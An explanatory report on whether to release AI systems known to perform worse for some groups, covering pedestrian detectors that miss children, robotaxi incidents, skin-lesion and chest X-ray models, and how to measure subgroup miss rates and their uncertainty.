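# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system that is known to fail for particular groups or situations

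## What is being decided, and the terms needed

AI systems that drive cars, read medical images or match faces make mistakes, and those mistakes affect some people more than others. Developers often learn this from their own tests before release, and sometimes from accidents afterwards. The company, a hospital or a regulator then has to choose whether to release the system anyway, release it with limits, or hold it back. The choice is hard because the system may help many other people, and may even help the group it serves worst.

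Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving division, faced this choice in 2023. Its driverless cars "may not exercise additional care around children", according to internal documents described in The Intercept's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*. Cruise ran fewer cars in the daytime and kept the rest on the road. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which technologies to use, faced a milder version of the problem with a skin-cancer tool called DERM. The tool looked about as accurate as a dermatologist, but nearly all the evidence came from people with white skin. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE allowed hospitals to use it but asked for a health professional to review the result for anyone with black or brown skin.

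### Error rates, baseline and disparity

A subgroup failure is a materially higher rate of harmful error for an identifiable set of people or situations than for the rest. These errors are either misses or false positives. The miss rate is the share of real cases, such as pedestrians or cancers, that the system fails to detect. Medical papers usually report its complement, sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 94% is a miss rate of 6%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the system wrongly flags, and its complement is specificity. A car that misses a pedestrian may hit them, while a false positive makes it brake unnecessarily. In a clinic, a miss can leave a cancer untreated, and a false positive can worry a patient and perhaps lead to a needless biopsy.

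The definition of a miss is partly a convention. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) counts a pedestrian as missed if the box the system draws overlaps the correct box by less than half. The paper treats the miss rate as an intuitive indicator of safety risk, since failing to detect a pedestrian can lead to a collision.

Suppose a tool looks for a cancer in 2,500 people from two groups. The counts are invented.

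| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the cancer | 200 | 50 |
| Cancers the tool misses | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 20% |
| People without the cancer | 1,800 | 450 |
| Healthy people the tool flags | 180 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Cancers doctors miss without the tool | 20 (10%) | 15 (30%) |

Overall the tool misses 20 of 250 cancers, or 8%, and a team that looked only at that figure would not notice Group B's higher miss rate. The disparity is the difference in performance between the groups, here 15 percentage points in the miss rate. The last row shows the baseline, which is what would happen to the same people without the system. On misses alone, Group B does better with the tool than at baseline, because the tool misses 10 of its cancers and unaided doctors would miss 15.

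If doctors alone would instead miss only 5 of Group B's cancers, the tool would still reduce total misses from 25 to 20, but Group B's misses would double from 5 to 10. This is a risk transfer, meaning that total harm falls while harm to one group rises. The tool and the disparity are the same in both versions of the example.

In practice, there is usually more than one baseline. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM missed 6% of cancers, against 3% for dermatologists working from photographs, and the two had similar false positive rates. In another, DERM missed 4%, against 6.2% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person, but it wrongly flagged 55% of harmless lesions, against under 23% for the dermatologists. The confidence intervals for the miss rates overlapped in both studies, so NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than either kind of dermatologist. Whether DERM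 raises more false alarms depends a good deal on which kind of dermatologist the patient would otherwise have seen.

### The options

*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) gives a developer three choices: delay release for all patients, release to all, or release only to the groups for which the system works. In practice, a developer can also change how the system behaves, where it runs and who checks it.

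- Release the system to everyone and accept that it works worse for some.
- Delay it for everyone until it works well enough for all groups.
- Release it only to the groups for which it works well enough. This is selective deployment.
- Restrict it by place, time or conditions. For an automated vehicle, the roads, places, hours, weather and speeds in which its designers mean it to operate are its operational design domain.
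- Change the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, a disease or an object. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.
- Let the system abstain, so that it gives no output on some cases and passes them to a person.
- Add human review, for everybody or for the affected group.
- Disclose the failure to the people who use the system or have to live alongside it.
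- Withdraw a system that is already in use.

Real decisions tend to combine several of these. NICE allowed DERM to be used for adults for three years, with human review for one group, informed consent from every patient, and regular monitoring. NICE will then look at the evidence again.

### Three facts that decide which options exist

Which of the listed options are open to a team depends mostly on three things: whether anyone can recognise the affected group at the moment of use, whether the person at risk is a user or a bystander, and what happens to the people left out.

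Withholding a system from a group requires knowing who is in the group. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss a breast cancer tool that Cambridge researchers built on data from almost a million women and offered only for women. That restriction is easy to apply because a clinic generally knows a patient's sex. Skin colour is harder to judge. Clinical experts advised NICE that studies should measure it with an instrument, because the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that doctors commonly use is less accurate.

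The group a model fails often has no name. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, point out that the patients on whom a model is unreliable may not match categories such as age, sex or ethnicity, and may sit at the intersection of several. Software can flag inputs that look unlike the training data, but it can fail on the patients it is meant to protect. Where there is no workable way to tell patients apart, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delay for everyone. Chatbots have the same problem. OpenAI gives its version of ChatGPT for teenagers to every under-18 it can detect, as Constantin reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so a fifteen-year-old who passes for an adult does not get that version.

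Cruise's dispute with its critics was also about recognition. Cruise conceded in its documents that its cars lacked precise software for identifying children and that it relied on remote workers to identify some of them. A spokesperson replied that the software had detected the children but failed to classify them as children. The company also put the risk of hitting a child at one collision in 300 million miles, and said no such collision had happened on the road. A car that detects a pedestrian can brake without classifying them as a child, but it needs that classification to slow down early in case a child darts out.

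Whether the person at risk can refuse matters just as much. Patients can refuse. NICE requires informed consent before AI plays any part in someone's care, and notes that some people will need extra help to understand what they are agreeing to. A robotaxi passenger can take another car, but a pedestrian in front of the robotaxi has no such choice. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, reports that in January 2026 a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. A human driver might have hit the child too, so the incident alone does not establish a subgroup failure, but it does show that the risk can fall on someone who did not choose to ride.

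In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court distinguished buyers from bystanders. A new car had swerved across the road, apparently after its drive shaft came loose, and hit another vehicle. The court reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker, while bystanders ordinarily can do neither, so bystanders need more protection if anything. In a deployment decision, disclosure and consent therefore protect bystanders much less than buyers. Parents who learn that a driverless car is worse at recognising children still have to walk their children to school. A person whose face a police camera scans in the street is in much the same position.

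Excluding people from a tool also raises the question of where they go instead. The case for the women-only breast cancer tool rests on the claim that men lose nothing, because their care stays the same. Goetz and colleagues go further and want excluded patients to see an expert clinician, so that they get an equivalent standard of care. That works only if there are enough clinicians. About a quarter of the lesions on England's urgent skin-cancer pathway were not eligible for DERM, for instance because they were on the palms or soles or were hidden by hair. A dermatologist can assess many of these from photographs, but NICE cites a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments and a 2021 count that found only 659 consultant dermatologists in England.

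The fallback may also be worse for the group that needs it. DERM's maker told NICE that clinicians are less accurate when assessing the skin of Black and Asian patients, and that these patients more often end up on slow waiting lists. The company has an interest in saying so, though NICE itself says skin cancer is harder to detect accurately in black or brown skin.

When a system abstains, meaning it declines to answer on uncertain cases, some people get an AI-assisted decision and others get an unaided human one. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can widen gaps in accuracy, because uncertain cases are concentrated among under-represented groups. Reporting that "the system defers on 10% of cases" therefore gives little information. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on qualifying AI agents for use in companies, argues more generally that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a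 deployment is acceptable, since it leaves out what happens to the deferred cases.

### Why a hospital and a car company face different choices

A hospital can usually look up who a patient is, ask permission, and fall back on a doctor. It can withhold a tool from just one group of patients, or have a clinician check the tool's output for that group the next day.

The operator of a driverless car cannot deploy it "for adults only", because the operator does not choose which pedestrians the car encounters. The operator can restrict where and when the car drives, how fast it goes, and how it behaves near a crossing. Cruise did this when it cut the number of cars it ran in the daytime, and it listed alternative routes and areas to avoid among its other measures. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of automated vehicles, doubted that such measures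 were enough. Asked how a company can be sure of avoiding something that its cars cannot always see, he told The Intercept, "You kind of can't". Running fewer cars in the daytime reduces the number of encounters with children but does not make each encounter safer. Koopman thought Cruise should have kept human safety drivers in the cars while the flaw lasted, which is a form of human review in which the reviewer has only seconds to act.

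Restricting where and when a system operates is an option, but operators can refuse it. When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses in 2025, authorities in Texas asked the company to suspend service in school districts. The company declined, saying its recent software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### Populations, situations and groups that nobody has tested

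The problem with children is different in kind from the school bus problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that they missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points on average. This failure affects a particular group of people, and a child is exposed to it on every street where such a detector is in use, at any hour.

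The school bus failure occurs in a particular situation. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation, a Waymo car with no safety operator stopped for a bus, then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. So the cars responded to the bus but misjudged when to move. This should be the easier kind of failure to repair, because the situation has visible markers and a timetable, so engineers can stage it on a test track and operators can schedule around it. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the software fix had worked, as most of the incidents had come after it, Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles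 over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The two sorts of failure overlap, since the people around a stopped school bus are mostly children. Li and colleagues also found a gap between men and women that became significant at night, so it involves both a population and a condition. Some failures are not tied to any population. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that detectors miss more pedestrians when something hides the lower body than when it hides the head or upper body. Anyone can be standing behind a parked car, so there is no group to exclude or warn, and the remedy has to be in the self-driving car's design or in where and how it drives.

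Groups for which a system is known to fail need to be distinguished from groups on which nobody has properly tested it. For DERM, patients with black or brown skin are in the second category. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the health service's response to NICE, says that performance in these patients has so far been similar to performance in everyone else, but that they make up few of the cases. Of the two studies with the baselines above, one included no people with black skin and the other 1%. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in patients with brown or black skin, but how reassuring that is depends on how many cancers the data included. If a tool catches all of 20 cancers (an invented figure), its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a tool with that miss rate would catch all 20 about one time in twenty.

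A finished product can be built with little data about some groups. Google trained the model underlying its DermAssist skin app on 16,530 samples and validated it on 4,146. People with the darkest skin type provided 46 of the training samples and one of the validation samples. Similarly, Cruise's engineers wrote that their cars had encountered so few children that there were "very few events to estimate risk from".

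The team can compare the harm from a known failure with the baseline and then choose, but it has no figure to compare for an untested group. If it excludes that group, it may never get that figure. A second read protects patients with darker skin while DERM continues to assess their lesions, so the missing data can accumulate over the three years.

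## Measuring the failure: the case of pedestrian detectors

To measure a subgroup failure, a team needs test cases for which it knows both the right answer and the group. It runs the system on them and compares the miss rates across groups. Researchers outside the car companies can do this for pedestrian detectors, the software that finds people in a car's camera images, because street photographs and many detectors are free to download. Their studies provide most of the public evidence that such software finds some people less reliably than others. One study's result had to be revised after it had been reported in the news.

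### The gap between children and adults

An early paper, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), found that several detectors did worse on pedestrians with skin types 4 to 6, the darker half of the Fitzpatrick scale. Another early paper, Martim Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found that detectors missed children more often than adults, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 according to a later summary by Khoshkdahan and colleagues. Brandao tested older techniques, which neural networks have since largely replaced.

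Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on eight neural networks. Four were general detectors, which also find cars and traffic lights, and four were built only for pedestrians. They tested these on 8,311 street images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k, a Berkeley collection from four cities. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult by appearance, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, who are easy to detect. That left 19,524 adults and 591 children.

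| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
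| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it does not come from a single detector or dataset.

Which detector is worst for children depends on the measure. RetinaNet has the widest percentage-point gap between miss rates for children and adults, Cascade R-CNN has the highest ratio of child to adult miss rates, and PRNet misses the most children. On these figures, a developer should still prefer Cascade R-CNN to PRNet because it misses far fewer children, even though it misses them five times as often as adults. A developer who picked the detector with the smallest gap would get CSP, which misses about half of all children.

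The most likely cause is size, since children take up fewer pixels. Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to have small bounding boxes, as children do. The 50-pixel limit probably makes the measured gap smaller than it would be at equal distances. A child 1.1 metres tall falls below 50 pixels at about 65% of the distance at which an adult of 1.7 metres does. The test therefore included adults at distances where it excluded children, and those distant adults are among the hardest to detect.

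### How many children a test needs

Children made up only 3% of the pedestrians in that study, and the size of the smaller group largely determines how precise a comparison can be. Suppose a detector misses 18 of 60 children and 60 of 600 adults. The miss rates are 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points. The usual estimate of the gap's standard error is the square root of p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂, where p is a group's miss rate and n is its size. Here that comes to 6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points.

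If the same test had included only 20 children and the detector had missed 6 of them, the gap would still be 20 points, but the interval would run from about 0 to 40. (The formula is rough with so few cases. Newcombe's formula is more accurate here and gives about 4 to 42.) A team with that result could not tell whether the gap was small or very large.

Adding more adults would hardly reduce the margin of error. With 60 children and unlimited adults, it would fall only from 11.8 points to 11.6. Reducing it to 5 points with the original 600 adults would take about 420 children. A company can therefore drive millions of miles and still know little about how well its system detects a rare group.

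The formula gives a gap of roughly 18 to 25 points for Cascade R-CNN's results on the 591 children. This range assumes that each labelled child is independent evidence. Six children in one school party, photographed in the same light and at the same distance, provide less evidence than six children on different streets, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

### The skin-tone result that changed

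In August 2023, the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues reported that the eight detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 percentage points. The press covered the finding. In *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*, Hope (2023) reported that autonomous vehicles might have more difficulty detecting dark-skinned pedestrians and children. Later versions of the paper give a gap of 0.44 points in the other direction, with the detectors missing 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned ones.

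An early version of the paper broke the results down by weather, which shows where the original gap came from. The table lists the dry-weather figures from that version beside the daytime figures from the latest one. The two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same images, but they are close enough to compare.

| Miss rate | Light skin, early | Dark skin, early | Light skin, latest | Dark skin, latest |
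|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet, the two weakest of the four general detectors, produced nearly all of the skin-tone gap. Their gaps were about 25 percentage points each, while the other six detectors averaged about one point. In the paper's latest version, the two detectors' miss rates for dark-skinned pedestrians have fallen from a third to about 4%, while their rates for light-skinned pedestrians have hardly changed. A better model would normally help both groups, so this looks more like the correction of a mistake in running or scoring the two detectors, though the figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

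The new average needs the same scrutiny as the old one. All four general detectors now miss light-skinned pedestrians slightly more often than dark-skinned ones, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the difference is significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian-only detectors miss dark-skinned pedestrians more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of those differences is significant. Averaging the two sets gives a difference near zero, which is not representative of either set.

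The lack of a statistically significant difference is also weak reassurance here. CSP's miss rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians, with a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of 7 points. CSP also misses more than 60% of all pedestrians in these images, so its results are a poor guide to how any car on the road would perform.

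The skin-tone results all come from BDD100k, the only one of the four datasets with skin-tone labels. It supplied 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern used the same collection of photographs, so it is the source of both the best-known finding of a skin-tone gap and the best-known finding of almost none. We can't infer from either finding how a detector would perform in Lagos or Mumbai.

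Corrections can take time to reach every passage and paper that repeats the original finding. One intermediate version of the paper, titled *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, listed skin tone among the significant biases and a few lines later gave the gap as 0.44 points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* still cited the original finding in June 2024. Anyone who relies on a subgroup figure in a deployment decision should look for the latest version of the paper and ask for the results for each model, because a car that used any of the other six detectors would never have had a gap near 7.52 points.

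### Darkness, posture and hidden legs

Pedestrian detectors miss both adults and children more often at night. In the latest version of the study by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate rises from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The gap between the two groups grows from 22.5 to 25.5 percentage points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse.

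There is good evidence that detectors miss children much more often than adults at night, but not that this gap is wider than in daylight. The reported percentages are consistent with a night-time sample of only 71 children, nearly all from one dataset. For Cascade R-CNN, the gap grows by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. For three of the eight detectors it shrinks, partly because a detector that already misses most adults in the dark has little room to do worse on children. PRNet, for example, misses 73% of adults at night. For an operator deciding whether to drive at night, the 63% figure matters more than the change in the gap.

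The result for women is better supported because the sample is much larger. By day, the detectors' miss rates for men and women differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points. At night, they miss 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. All eight detectors miss women more often at night, six of them by a statistically significant margin. When day and night are pooled, the gap is only 1.2 points and is not significant, so a team that didn't test them separately would have missed the night-time difference.

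Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied pedestrians' posture, which changes from moment to moment. They used images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and computed posture from existing annotations of each person's joints instead of labelling it by hand. They tested eight detectors, including recent models from the YOLO family.

| Comparison | Average gap in miss rate | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
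| Legs together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 points | 0.16 |
| Arms straight, against an elbow bent | 4.9 points | 0.12 |
| Seen from the side, against from behind | 6.3 points | 0.15 |
| Seen from the side, against from the front | 3.0 points | 0.07 |
| Ankle hidden, against ankle visible | about 23 points | about 0.55 |

All these gaps are statistically significant, but that means little with so many pedestrians. For leg posture, a gap of just 0.4 points would have passed the usual test. The paper therefore also reports an effect size, Cohen's h, which measures how far apart two proportions are regardless of sample size and is calculated as 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The posture gaps are below "small" on average, while hidden ankles produce a medium effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average gap between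 children and adults works out at an h of 0.43, and the gap for Cascade R-CNN at 0.63.

However, an effect size does not measure danger. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often waiting at the kerb, so a 3-point gap may matter more for them than a larger gap for people walking along the pavement. The posture gaps also persisted among pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, so size does not explain them, though it probably explains much of the trouble with children.

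Miss rates also depend heavily on the confidence threshold. One YOLO model missed 6% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every box it drew, regardless of confidence, but 62% when they counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1% to 11%. Miss rates from two studies are directly comparable only if the studies set their thresholds in the same way.

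### Testing many groups, and finding new ones

A careful team will want to check age, sex, skin tone, clothing, posture, weather, time of day, and combinations of these. Each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector treats everyone identically and a team runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. False alarms are very unlikely to explain the finding on children, since chance would produce one or two significant results out of 32 and Li and colleagues found 30.

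The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test, for instance a significance level of 0.25% when running 20 of them. This makes real failures in small groups harder to detect, and small groups are often the ones at issue. A better approach for a safety decision is to search freely in one set of data and then test the few worst candidates on fresh data. A team can also slow the car down while it waits for the second result, because it does not need to prove a failure at the 5% level before taking a simple precaution.

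*SubROC* (2025), by Siegl and colleagues, is a software tool that searches combinations of recorded attributes, such as sex together with marital status, for those where a classifier does unusually badly or well. It tests whether the differences are statistically significant and adjusts for the mix of positive and negative cases, which otherwise makes some groups look worse than they are. A similar search of pedestrian data might show that a detector does badly on people seen from the side, at night, in rain, even if no one had thought to check that combination.

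A search over the labels can only combine what somebody has recorded. If no one has noted which pedestrians use a wheelchair, the search won't find that the detector misses them. A team can partly get around this by looking through the missed cases by eye, or by using software to group similar images, and then asking what the failures share. Someone still has to label the suspected group in the detected cases too, because calculating a miss rate requires both missed and detected cases.

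### What an unequal score can hide

A gap in miss rates between groups shows that the detector does worse on one group, but not why. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 30% by night, regardless of group. If one group does 20% of its walking at night and another does 60%, their overall miss rates will be 14% and 22%. The second group is at greater risk, and an operator should care about that. Better headlights might reduce that risk, but retraining the detector on more daytime pictures of the group would not.

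Pfohl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal scores are an unreliable test of fairness where groups differ in their circumstances, because even a good model can then score differently across them. If the test data leave people out unevenly, the comparison may also be wrong, and no statistical test can correct it without assumptions about who is missing. The 50-pixel limit does this by removing more children than adults. Pfohl and colleagues recommend stating the suspected causes explicitly and comparing like with like, for example children and adults of the same height in pixels.

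If the gap vanished in that comparison, a developer would know to try sharper cameras before collecting more pictures of children. But it would be a mistake to report that the detector is fair to children after controlling for size. Children cannot choose to be taller, so their overall miss rate still describes their risk and is the one to use when deciding whether to deploy. The size-adjusted rate helps engineers find the cause of the gap.

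A shrinking gap can also mislead. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a general YOLO model on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.25, the gap between people with hidden and visible ankles fell from about 33 points to 21, but the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. The retrained model must therefore have missed more of the people whose ankles were visible, so part of the narrowing came from doing worse on the easier group. With no threshold, the retrained model missed fewer people overall, so a developer might recover the loss by lowering the threshold.

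### Groups that the benchmarks leave out

Developers tend to improve what the standard tests measure. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) examines nuScenes, a widely used dataset that combines camera images with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its annotators labelled adults, children, construction workers and police officers separately, but the official benchmark merges them into "pedestrian". The annotators drew about 208,000 boxes around adults and 2,066 around children. Missing every child would therefore lower a detector's overall detection rate for pedestrians by less than one percentage point.

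Wheelchair users fare worse. The dataset contains 503 boxes for them, and the benchmark excludes them from scoring, along with strollers. Other evidence suggests this omission matters. *WheelPose* (2024) reports that existing pose estimation models, which locate a person's joints in an image, perform poorly on wheelchair users because the training data contain so few of them. The study used artificial images of wheelchair users, generated in a game engine, to improve the models. It did not test pedestrian detectors in cars, and a detector can find a person without locating their joints. But a team that used such a model to label posture automatically in its test images could mislabel wheelchair users too.

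When Peri and colleagues retrained lidar detectors to name every category, the detectors scored 0.1 out of 100 for children. The score, average precision, combines how many children a detector finds with how often it is right when it reports one. It gives no credit for a child labelled as an adult, so a score of 0.1 does not mean that the detectors missed practically every child. Peri and colleagues think this is too harsh for a safety test, because a car can still brake for a child it has taken for an adult. They proposed a second score that ignores such mix-ups. With that score, and with a camera checking the lidar's results, the score for children rose to 16.9.

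*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) raised the ordinary score for children to 32.1 by combining the two sensors better, while rival methods scored 6.0 or less. The score was still low compared with other categories, which the paper attributes to a small child near a camera looking much like a tall adult far away. Cruise's defence also rested on the difference between detecting a child and classifying one, and a measurement that mixes the two cannot show whether the defence is true. Anyone who publishes a figure for children should report separately how many the system failed to detect and how many it detected but classified as adults.

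### From a missed frame to a collision

Li and colleagues tested detectors on single photographs. A moving car takes many pictures a second, and its tracking software links them, so it can keep track of a person detected in one frame even if the detector misses them in the next. How much this helps depends on whether misses in different frames are independent.

If a detector misses children in 40% of frames and each miss is independent of the others, it will miss a child who is in view for ten frames in all ten about once in 10,000 times. But the detector could have the same miss rate per frame because it never finds 40% of children, due to their size or what they are standing behind, and always finds the rest. In that case, it misses 40% of children in all ten frames.

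Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, and the pedestrian studies give reasons to worry about the second. A child stays small from one frame to the next. While someone waits behind a parked car, their legs stay hidden and their feet stay together. Measuring this requires following each person from frame to frame in video and recording how many people the system never finds and how late it finds the others.

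Late detection matters because it leaves the car less distance to brake. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers 13 metres in a second. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the system reacts at once, the car stops with about 7 metres to spare. If it detects the child one second late, the car hits the child at about 21 miles an hour. A test that recorded only whether the system ever detected the child would count both cases as successes.

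Other sensors should reduce the misses, though not equally for everyone. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared three camera-based detectors with three that use lidar. The lidar-based detectors found more of the pedestrians, and the performance of the camera-based ones fell more with distance. Radar can also detect objects in the dark, when cameras work poorly.

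Researchers disagree about how reliably lidar detects small people. Peri and colleagues say that lidar detectors find most objects but classify them poorly. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, argues that this does not hold for small or distant objects, which return only a few laser points. It adds a camera branch to find objects that lidar misses, using models trained on billions of internet images, which include far more construction workers than any driving dataset. The argument about lidar is persuasive for a distant child, since a smaller body reflects fewer pulses. If it is right, lidar and cameras have trouble with the same people, and a developer cannot multiply their miss rates as though the sensors failed independently.

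Some misses are harmless. The studies count a missed child on the far pavement the same as a missed child in the road, and they count a badly placed box as a miss even though a car might well brake for it. The 20-point gap therefore can't be converted into a number of extra collisions, and it doesn't show that driverless cars hit children twice as often as adults.

### What is public about the cars on the road

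Li and colleagues tested eight detectors, all research models that anyone can download. A commercial robotaxi runs its company's own software, trained on the company's own data, and usually has several kinds of sensor, so its gap may be much smaller or affect different people. Operators do not appear to have published miss rates by age, skin tone or disability for the systems in their cars. Company researchers do publish methods, but those at Waabi evaluated theirs partly on an in-house highway dataset. Crash reports are public, but they cover collisions and not the near misses that would show a weakness earlier.

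A regulator or a city therefore has good reason to ask an operator how well its system detects children, and cannot answer the question well from published research. It can usefully ask for results on tracked pedestrians rather than single frames, including the distance at which the system first detects children and adults, by day and by night, and the number of children behind each figure. If a figure is based on only 20 children, the operator does not yet have a reliable answer either.

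## Where medical AI fails particular patients, and why

Medical AI is easier for outsiders to study than driverless cars because hospitals in several countries have released hundreds of thousands of anonymised scans, along with each patient's age, sex and sometimes race. Researchers have used these scans to measure which patients' illnesses the models miss and, more recently, to work out why. The cause matters when deciding whether to release a model, because more training data fixes only some of these failures.

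### Chest X-rays that the model calls healthy

*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* recounts a 2021 finding by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues that chest X-ray models tended to classify ill people as healthy more often in underserved groups, and more often still among patients who belonged to more than one such group. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a newer kind of model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without disease labels. On 666 Stanford X-rays that three radiologists had also read, CheXzero matched or outperformed the radiologists overall, but its miss rates differed more than theirs between men and women, old and young, and Black and white patients.

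On a much larger set of images from Boston, CheXzero wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. On Spanish images, the gap between the sexes exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between the youngest and oldest adults exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

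The gaps recur across datasets, so they are unlikely to be specific to one hospital. But some of the statistics look more certain than they are. The paper reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁰⁰ for one comparison with the radiologists, probably from resampling the same 666 images 1,000 times. The groups with more misses also had fewer false alarms. A single threshold produces that pattern if the model generally gives young patients lower scores, so part of the gap may come from the choice of threshold.

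### Dark skin or unfamiliar disease

*Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2021) tested leading AI models for diagnosing skin disease on a new set of images with varied skin tones and laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models scored 29 to 40 percent lower than in their original tests. The journal version, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), adds that dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, and that further training on the new images closed the models' gap between light and dark skin.

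*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) pooled six later studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker skin. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Patients with darker skin may also have different diseases from the ones a model was trained on. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. A model trained on skin cancers averaged 62% accuracy across familiar diagnoses. On a set dominated by other complaints, such as eczema and infections, its accuracy was 21% across seven categories, where guessing would give 14%. When the diseases were roughly the same, the gap between the best-served and worst-served skin-tone groups was 10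 to 18 points across four models. The worst-served group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

The test had only 55 to 77 images per skin-tone group, so a model that served all three groups equally well would still typically show a difference of about 10 points between them by chance. The study is therefore weak evidence that skin tone causes small failures, though it is good evidence that unfamiliar diseases cause large ones.

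*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco and found that its errors were associated with the type of condition, not with age, sex or skin type. But the study has the same limit, because only 63 of the cases were recorded as the two darkest skin types. The model's accuracy on these 63 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, enough to hide a serious gap.

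Some newer tools may have no accuracy gap between skin tones. *DermINO* (2025) reports consistent accuracy across all six skin types for its own model. A hospital buying a skin tool should therefore ask for that tool's results and number of cases for each skin tone, and for the list of conditions it was trained on.

### Language models

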